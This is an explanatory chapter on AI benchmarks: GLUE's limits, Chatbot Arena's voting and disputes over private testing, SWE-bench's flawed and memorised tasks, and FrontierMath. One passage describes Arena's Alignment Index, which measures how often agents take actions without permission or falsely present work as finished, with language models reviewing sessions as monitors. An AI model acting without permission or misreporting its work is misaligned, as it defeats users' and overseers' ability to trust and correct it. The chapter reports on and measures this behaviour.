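Raji and colleagues argue that a fixed set of data cannot represent language understanding in general, a problem that better weights would not solve. They compare GLUE and ImageNet to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that promises to show everything in the whole wide world. In their view, if GLUE measured general understanding, its makers would have derived the tasks from a theory of what understanding involves. But availability and convenience strongly influenced the selection. All the tasks are in English, and they hardly test the use of context to work out what a speaker means. They also mix knowledge of language with knowledge of the world, so a low score does not show which one a model lacks.

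Raji and colleagues warn that people draw conclusions the tasks cannot support. When DeBERTa passed the human baseline, Microsoft called it "an important milestone toward general AI". Averages also hide the fact that the same score can be adequate for one task and not another. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

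GLUE supplied evidence for this criticism. It included a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, which did not count towards the average, to test particular points of language and logic. One item pairs "I have never seen a hummingbird" with "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying". The first sentence implies the second, but not the reverse. When models had passed the human average on the nine main tasks, they still scored only 0.42 on this set, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human experts had scored 0.80. The leaderboard showed a real advance on the nine tasks, but it did not prove human-level understanding.

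Raji and colleagues accept the narrower and more useful claim that GLUE can show whether a model transfers what it has learned between the included tasks. For broader questions, they recommend methods such as analysing a model's errors, testing it on items designed to expose specific weaknesses, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

Later test designers often left the same gap between the name of an ability and the data. For *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, looking at how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks and analysed the scores. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that has no clear and generally accepted definition. Only about half of the papers argued that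 their test measured what it was supposed to. 38% reused material from existing benchmarks or exams, which makes it more likely that models have already seen the answers. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

These figures describe what researchers did to justify their benchmarks, and a poorly justified benchmark may still be a good one. A large difference in scores on thousands of items is also convincing without a statistical test. But where the top models are a point apart, as they were on SuperGLUE, a reader of most of these papers could not tell whether the winner was better or had scored higher by chance. Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for people designing new benchmarks.

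### Training on the test task

Comparisons also became harder with models such as GPT-3 because the models no longer shared a set of training examples. GLUE gave every entrant the same examples for each task, although the models had already been trained on different texts. For MMLU, developers train their models on their own huge collections of web text, and outsiders usually do not know how many exam-style questions those collections contain.

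Hardt calls the resulting problem training on the test task. A model that has practised on many multiple-choice questions may score higher on MMLU than a better model that has not. This differs from contamination because the model need not have seen any of the actual test questions.

Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same preparation before the test. Suppose model P scores 70% on a multiple-choice exam and model Q scores 64%. The evaluators then fine-tune both models (briefly continue their training) on practice questions that are not in the exam. P has already seen many such questions and rises only to 71%, while Q rises to 75%. P's original lead came from practice, and Q is the better model once both have had it. If P had stayed ahead, the evaluators could be more confident that its lead reflected something other than practice. They do not need to know what was in either model's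 original training data, or to retrain the models from scratch.

Fine-tuning requires access that companies do not always give outsiders. It also cannot reliably remove test answers that a model has already memorised, so evaluators still have to check for contamination. The adjusted scores, 71% and 75%, are the better comparison for a researcher who wants to know which training method works better. Someone who plans to use one of the models as supplied, on questions much like those in the exam, has good reason to look at the original scores of 70% and 64%.

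## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by users' votes

Because MMLU's questions are public, developers can train a model on them or on similar ones. Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, has no fixed questions. Visitors write their own, compare the answers of two language models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. It became the most closely watched leaderboard in AI. Its operators have since formed a company and now call it Arena.

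### From votes to ratings

A visitor writes a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or against both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

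The simplest ranking would count how often each model wins, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would then look too good. Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings, which come from chess, and later switched to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for estimating strength from paired comparisons. Each language model i has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

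P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The usual scale expresses each strength as a rating R, with π = 10^(R/400), so the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)).

Ignoring ties, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) is about 0.64. A model with a ten-point lead should win only about 51.4%, and it would take nearly 5,000 direct comparisons between the two models for that result to be two standard errors above an even split.

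The method can also rank models that users have never compared directly. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time. This works only if voters judge all three on similar prompts and enough comparisons link every group of models to the rest.

Arena excludes some votes from its rankings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a limit on repeated prompts removes about 10% of votes, and a filter for prompts that try to make a model identify itself removes less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from users whose voting looks arbitrary.

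### From a university project to a company

In 2024 the site was an open-source project with more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran it with a Berkeley laboratory, said that all its funding came from gifts of money, cloud computing and access to models, with "no strings attached". In September 2024 the site moved to its own web address, lmarena.ai.

AI companies were soon competing for first place. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that a Google Gemini model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and a newer Gemini model took first place the next day. They suspect that Google was testing several versions at once, since a company could hardly develop a new model in a week.

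In April 2025 the Berkeley researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which used the name LMArena. The site then had about a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The company raised $100 million in May 2025 and began selling evaluations to businesses, developers and AI laboratories that September. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million. The investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led that round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). The company shortened its name to Arena the same month.

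*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Arena's paid service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year and every major AI laboratory used the leaderboard. In October two venture capital firms, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, led a $200 million investment that valued Arena at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena (2026) says it has more than ten million users a month, who have cast over 82 million votes.

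Laboratories can therefore be customers of the company that ranks their models. This does not mean that payment affects a model's rank, but the project's 2024 assurance that it was funded only by gifts no longer applies.

### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, entered the leaderboard in second place. Users were confused because they found it worse than models ranked below it. The version on the leaderboard, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the one people could download. According to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025), Meta had customised the leaderboard version to appeal to human voters.

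In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, the ranked version was asked what time it was and responded with bulleted options, bold text and emojis without answering the question.

LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules. There is no sign that LMArena had miscounted the votes. The rating was for the experimental model, but readers naturally took it for the rating of the model they could use.

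Arena later addressed this in its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). As of 30 April 2026, a company that wants a public score for a model before its general release must confirm in writing that the pre-release and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### Private tests and the best score

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared a few weeks after the Llama 4 release. Singh and colleagues combined several data sources covering two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories, from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They began investigating after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than competing models.

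For "The Leaderboard Illusion", researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and looked for models under code names. They asked each model who had made it, so their counts are approximate because a model may answer wrongly. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, all tested shortly before the Llama 4 release, and ten to Google. Reka, a small company, had one, and academic laboratories had none.

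A company could see the scores of its private models, release the version it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished. Picking the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's strength because scores vary partly by chance. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

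Arena replied that the simulation was unrelated to its data, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. By its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much the versions differ. A rating based on 3,000 votes against an equally strong opponent has a standard error of about six points. The best of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average, so Arena's figure is roughly what luck alone would produce. A 50-point gain from testing 20 versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With thousands of votes per version, scores could vary that much only if voters really liked some versions much more than others.

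Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected, correctly, that the margins of error of roughly 20 points either way overlapped, so the copies were not measurably different. But a company that could publish only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

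New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but a version that voters really prefer keeps its advantage. Arena regards private testing as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is reasonable if the eventual users want what the voters want. But a company that tests 27 versions can also fit its model more closely to the voters' tastes than a rival that tests one.

The two sides also disagreed about whether every company had the same opportunity. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena answered that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that anyone could submit as many versions as it had the capacity to test, and that large laboratories developed more models. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The May 2024 version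 of the policy offered anonymous tests with private results but did not mention testing many versions at once, so a small laboratory could easily have missed that option.

In its first public reply, Arena also stressed that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison objected that this didn't answer the main criticism, since a company could still use the scores to choose which model to release and keep the lower scores hidden.

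### Access to prompts and the removal of models

A company that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt the site sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena complained that the researchers had undercounted open models, whose share it gave as 40.9%. The paper's two groups add up to 38.6%, so the dispute is mostly about which models to call open.

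The imbalance arose partly because the site showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while a Reka model appeared in at most 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

Old prompts are useful to developers because people ask the same things again. Of the prompts that Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate what a company could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a language model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena conversations (0%, 30% or 70%). They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of a human choosing the better answer.

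| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, while performance on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. Arena objected that the experiment involved no human votes and so could not support a claim about its leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its results agree closely with Arena's rankings, but that agreement might weaken for a model trained on Arena prompts. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena prompts helps with similar ones, but weaker evidence of how many places a company would gain on the leaderboard.

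The site also retires models. Singh and colleagues found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site officially listed only 47 models as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 89% of open-source ones.

Retiring models can distort the ranking because users' prompts change over time. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If, in 2023, the site had retired a model that was unusually good at Russian, the model's rating would hardly reflect that skill and would be too low for the prompts people wrote a year later. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through produced a different ranking from keeping all four. The simulation shows how retirement could cause an error, but not how large the error was on the real leaderboard.

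Arena has since adopted some of the paper's recommendations. It keeps a public list of retired models. In July 2025 it improved its method of giving less weight to comparisons between models that are often paired. This keeps frequent appearances from biasing the ratings, but it doesn't distribute prompts more evenly. Since September 2025 Arena has marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

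Singh and colleagues most urgently wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has done neither, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, explicitly lets companies test several versions, subject to capacity, and withdraw an unreleased model from testing.

### What voters reward

Even if every company had the same access, a vote would still reflect more than whether an answer is correct. Longer answers tend to win, as do answers with headings, lists and bold text. In 2024 Li and colleagues tried to separate these effects from the rest of a model's appeal by adding measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model. With one measure, such as length, the formula is

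ln[P / (1 − P)] = (θ_A − θ_B) + β(x_A − x_B),

where P is the probability that A wins, θ is a model's strength (the logarithm of π), x is the length of its answer, and β is the effect of length on votes. A program estimates the strengths and β together from all the votes.

Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of comparisons, a lead of 100 points, and usually writes longer answers. Suppose also that, based on votes across the whole site, we estimate that a model whose answers were longer by this much would win 57% of the votes against an otherwise equal model. The extra length is then worth about 49 points. Subtracting it leaves A with a lead of about 51 points, so the formula predicts that A would win about 57% of comparisons if both models' answers were the same length.

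The adjustment accounts only for the features Li and colleagues measured, length and formatting, so a model could still gain from a friendly tone or a compliment to the user. Meta had tuned its experimental Maverick for conversation, and lists and bold text are only part of a conversational style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes on 116 models, cast on the French government-backed site Compar:IA, and finds that the effects of formatting, length and word choice overlap, which makes them hard to separate. In August 2025 Arena left the adjustment out of its web search ranking because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat.

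### Faulty measurement or accurate record?

In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left. It corrected for this as it had for style, by adding a term to the formula. Few people would object to this correction, because an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality.

Length and formatting are harder to dismiss. A longer answer may include an explanation the voter wanted, and numbered steps can make instructions easier to follow. In such cases the adjustment removes credit the model deserves. *What Wins a Vote?* reports that Li and colleagues could not determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. Comparing the adjusted ranking with tests of knowledge or reasoning would not fully settle this, since those tests don't score how clearly an answer is explained.

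Critics think the votes measure the wrong thing. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards based on votes show how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how well models do long and consequential work. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that votes favour answers that seem helpful and put little pressure on models to be correct, honest or safe. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer included a made-up line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The percentage is hard to interpret because people can reasonably disagree about which of two good answers is better, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in expert evaluation. But the example does show that voters can prefer an answer that contains false information.

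The leaderboard is probably an accurate record of what its voters choose. They do not know which model they are judging, they have cast millions of votes, and the published margins of error show how uncertain each rating is. But it records only one group's choices. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the public data do not identify voters and that one person may vote many times. Singh and colleagues believe that software developers are overrepresented among the users. They cite a set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A hospital or a law firm has little reason to assume that its staff would vote the same way.

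The voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people have become more demanding. It uses Arena because voters there have judged some unchanged models over many months. Higher standards don't necessarily change the ranking, because it depends on how models compare with one another. But they could make a model disappoint more users than it did a year earlier, even if it hasn't become worse.

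The made-up film quotation is a different problem from a preference for long answers. Someone who asks for a line from a film presumably wants the real one, but may vote for an invented line because it sounds right. The vote then correctly records which answer the person chose, even though it wasn't what they wanted. Adjusting for style cannot solve this, because the formula contains no information about which answer is true.

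Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. This leaderboard uses evidence such as whether users download the finished files or have to correct the model. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents take actions without permission or falsely present work as finished. The index at first depended on users objecting to such failures, which they do not always notice. Since November, language models from several laboratories have read each sampled session in full, and Arena counts a failure when most of them agree that one occurred. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), the measured failure rates generally rose after the change, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

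## SWE-bench: a coding test that companies adopted, corrected and then questioned

Voters on Chatbot Arena sometimes prefer a false answer because it sounds right. Code is easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it works. In October 2023, researchers at Princeton University released SWE-bench, which measures how often AI systems can fix real bugs in existing programs. AI companies later made it the main coding score they reported. OpenAI paid for a corrected version in 2024, then advised other companies in 2026 to stop reporting scores on it.

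### From a bug report to a score

The tasks come from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and try to improve. Someone who has fixed a bug submits the fix as a pull request. The programmers in charge of the project, called maintainers, then decide whether to merge the change into the official code.

One task concerns Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Django compared each new username with this pattern:

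`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The brackets list the permitted characters, which are letters, digits, underscores and four punctuation marks. The signs outside the brackets mark the start and end of the name. But in Python the final dollar sign also allows a line break after the last character, so Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. Grosse reported the problem in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* and suggested ending the pattern with `\Z`, which allows nothing after the last character.

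An AI system working on this task gets the bug report and a copy of Django's code from before the fix. The pattern appears twice, once for names in basic English letters and once for names in any script, and the system has to find both copies and change them to:

`^[\w.@+-]+\Z`

A scoring program then runs tests that the system has not seen. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's tests, lists names that Django must accept, such as "jean-marc", and names it must reject, such as "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The original code fails because it accepts the name with the line break. A system that changed only one copy of the pattern would also fail, as would one that banned hyphens.

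*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks drawn from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. The researchers chose pull requests that maintainers had merged, that fixed a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. Most tasks also include dozens of tests that passed both before and after the fix, to catch changes that break something else. A system resolves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

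One task came from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. When a certain setting was on, one section of a page was formatted incorrectly. A model edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, so the edit failed a test with the setting off.

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. An average project had 438,000 lines of code, far more than a model could read at once, so a search program picked out files that looked relevant. When the researchers supplied exactly the files that the human programmer had changed, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8%.

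### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Few people paid attention to SWE-bench until early 2024, when the start-up Cognition launched a coding agent called Devin and advertised its score on the test. *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, Latent Space's interview with the test's co-creator John Yang, describes the competition that followed. The test's makers rank models from OpenAI and Anthropic and now list both companies among their supporters.

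The March 2024 and July 2025 scores in the table below come from SWE-bench's website. The August 2024 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), and the next two from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Ofir Press, another co-creator, gave the April 2026 score on the forum Hacker News, and van Weelie's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports the June score.

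| Date | Version | System | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Original | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
| March 2024 | Original | SWE-agent | 12.47% |
| August 2024 | Original | Top agent | 20% |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| July 2025 | Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 65% |
| About August 2025 | Verified | Top model | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Verified | Top model | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Verified | Anthropic model | 93.9% |
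| June 2026 | Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and the software around the models changed. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the Verified version in the same month.

### Software and training built around the test

Some of the early gains came from new agent software rather than better models. SWE-agent, from the Princeton group, let a model open files, run commands and correct its own mistakes. *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) describes another system, MAGIS, which split planning and coding among agents with different roles. On SWE-bench Lite, a cheaper set of 300 easier tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based set-up and 28.3% with an agent called CodeR.

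A leaderboard of such systems does not show how much of a score is due to the model. The test's makers therefore added a ranking in which every model uses the same simple agent, mini-SWE-agent. The agent's first version had about 100 lines of Python and reached 65% on Verified, which suggests that newer models depended less on elaborate software.

Researchers also copied the format to make training data. Jimenez and colleagues had released 19,000 training tasks from 37 other projects along with the test. SWE-smith, released in 2025, automatically breaks working code until some of its tests fail, creating repair tasks for training models. According to Princeton RSE's *NeurIPS spotlight*, SWE-smith generated 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, and a model trained with it scored 40.2% on Verified, then a record for open-source models.

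This is a clear case of what Moritz Hardt calls training on the test task. The training covers small repairs to code that already has tests, but a developer's job also includes deciding what to build and how to organise it.

### OpenAI's corrected version

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous abilities in its models. Underestimating a model's abilities is a safety problem in that setting, and OpenAI found tasks that were almost impossible to pass. In one, a user had reported that a setting in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, had no effect. The hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the AI system could not see.

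OpenAI worked with 93 developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers examined each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of the three found a serious problem. The developers flagged unclear descriptions in 38.3% of the tasks and tests that might reject a correct fix in 61.1%. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks overall. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks and, together with the original researchers, released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

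The new version was easier partly because it had fewer long tasks. The developers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced programmer more than an hour, compared with under 10% in Verified. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training.

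### The 2026 audit

By February 2026 the record on Verified had risen only six points in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test was responsible for the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, could be solved in many ways, but the tests worked only if the solution included a function named `get_annotation`. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs, and the task described only one but tested all three. The other seven had various problems.

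The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because its model often failed them. The 82 flawed tasks are still 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, had estimated the error rate at 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, which means it failed only 25 of the 500 tasks and passed at least 57 of the 82. This assumes Anthropic used the full set, as it has for recent releases according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model might guess a missing name from the style of the surrounding code or remember the original fix, or OpenAI's reviewers might have been too strict.

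OpenAI found evidence that its own GPT-5.2 was relying on memory when it solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized from the benchmark. All three reproduced fixes or descriptions from some tasks. Given only the ID of the Django username task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change. If it passed that task, the result would not show whether it had found the bug or reproduced a memorized answer.

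OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Its examples prove that contamination occurred, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests people trust, but its own models were then behind Google's Gemini 3 on Pro, according to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*.

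Press replied on Hacker News that Verified was saturated at 93.9%, but that companies with lower scores still had room to improve. He added that every benchmark eventually saturates and that his team was already building new ones. Other users objected that he had not addressed the faulty tests or the memorised answers. One argued that the test could still separate a model at 40% from one at 90%, but not one at 90% from one at 93%. This fits the evidence well, because memorised answers and flawed tasks could easily account for a few points but are unlikely to explain a gap of 50.

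### Successors to SWE-bench

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, released SWE-bench Pro in 2025. It has 1,865 longer tasks, according to the software company Tessl, and some use private code. Yang had not approved the use of the SWE-bench name but called the new test a great benchmark.

The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and researchers identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers identified 249 (34.1%). Some tasks' tests were too strict, as in Verified, while others were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm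 Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' records of later changes. Epoch AI prevents such copying on Verified by deleting those records and blocking internet access.

OpenAI attributes many of the faults to building tasks from pull requests. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and have no reason to make the tests accept every other correct solution.

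The SWE-bench team's CodeClash, released in November 2025, replaces bug reports with contests between programs, for instance in a strategy game called Halite. Each agent maintains its own program and improves it over several rounds. An agent cannot succeed by memorising one correct answer, because its opponents change. But the results are relative, as on Chatbot Arena, so a win shows only that an agent did better than its opponents.

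Like SWE-bench, Real-SWE tests work on existing software, but it uses private code licensed from companies. Its tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks. The company reports 640 attempts by eight combinations of model and agent software, or eight attempts per task for each combination. Repeating the same tasks gives little information about how a model would do on others. If a model usually solved a task either every time or never, the standard error of its score would be about 15 percentage points.

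*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* lists other likely replacements, including DeepSWE, which tests whether agents can add features, and ProgramBench, from the SWE-bench team, in which models write programs from scratch. How capable a model appears depends heavily on the test. Claude Fable 5, which scored 95.0% on Verified, had 80.3% on Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, another coding test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

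### Would maintainers merge the code?

Even with perfect tests, a score would show only that a model's code works as the tests require. Maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that passing tests did not guarantee good code.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The changes covered 95 of Verified's 500 tasks, and most had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which changes humans had written. They said whether they would merge each change and gave a reason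 if they would not.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although all of them had been good enough for the project at the time. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with changes accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge.

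Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's style. Others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the benchmark's tests. Code quality was a bigger problem for GPT-5 than for Anthropic's models.

The 68% is based on only 47 fixes, so it has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which METR's margins of error don't include. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after maintainers comment on it. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. But the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to supply new tests, which made acceptance easier. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not apply to the models of late 2026.

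METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit on one point, but both can be right. METR's maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 tasks, and found an acceptable change for only one task. OpenAI found that many tests could reject correct solutions. But OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed and considered solutions that would work, while METR's maintainers judged particular changes and could reject working code for poor quality. For example, a test may reject working code because a function has the wrong name, yet not check whether the code is readable.

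### Does it save developers work?

Code that is fit to merge may still save no time, because someone has to review it. Suppose a developer needs W minutes to write a fix and R minutes to review a model's version. If a share p of the model's fixes are good enough, and the developer starts again whenever one is not, the average time saved per task is

pW − R.

If writing a fix takes 20 minutes and reviewing one takes 8, the developer saves an average of two minutes per task when half the fixes are good enough, but loses three when only a quarter are. A rejected fix can also be a useful starting point, which would save more time.

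In early 2025, when the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. METR finds the slowdown slightly less surprising now that it knows how many of the code changes that pass the tests would be rejected by maintainers. Models have improved greatly since then. In June 2026 the payments company Stripe said that Claude Fable 5 had converted part of a 50-million-line codebase in one day. Stripe estimated that the job would have taken a team more than two months without the model. Even if that estimate were several times too high, the saving would be substantial.

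## Mathematics problems as an AI benchmark

A mathematician can avoid the memorised fixes and faulty tests that weakened SWE-bench by inventing a new problem with exactly one right answer. In late 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of such problems. Models solved 2% of them at first and 94% by September 2026. By then AI companies were also trying their models on unsolved problems, and thousands of mathematicians had signed a declaration calling this harmful to their field.

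### FrontierMath and its funding

More than 70 mathematicians worked with Epoch AI on the benchmark, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author wrote problems for the benchmark, describes how it grew. The first three tiers have about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to beginning graduate level. People expected scores to stay below 5% for years, but within months models were solving 10% to 25% of the problems. Epoch AI then added Tier 4, with 50 problems of the kind a professor might work on or give to a gifted postdoc.

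Every problem, however abstract, must have a single exact number as its answer, usually with 20 digits or more, so that a program can mark it instantly. A random guess at a 20-digit answer has about one chance in 10²⁰ of being right, compared with one in four on MMLU. But the rule excludes problems that ask for a proof, such as showing that there are infinitely many primes. A model might also find the right number by spotting a pattern in small cases, without being able to prove that the pattern continues. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions, for similar reasons, how far mathematics benchmarks test reasoning.

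OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which led to a dispute over the score of its o3 model. The company turned out to have access to nearly all the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI had kept back only 50 problems for independent testing. Both organisations responded that a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems.

Even under such an agreement, OpenAI could have tested many versions on the problems and released the one that scored best, as companies could on Chatbot Arena, although access alone does not show that it did. The 50 hidden problems offer a partial check, since a model that does much worse on them than on the rest has probably benefited from its maker's access. But if a model solves 25% of problems, its score on 50 has a standard error of about six percentage points, so only a large gap would be convincing.

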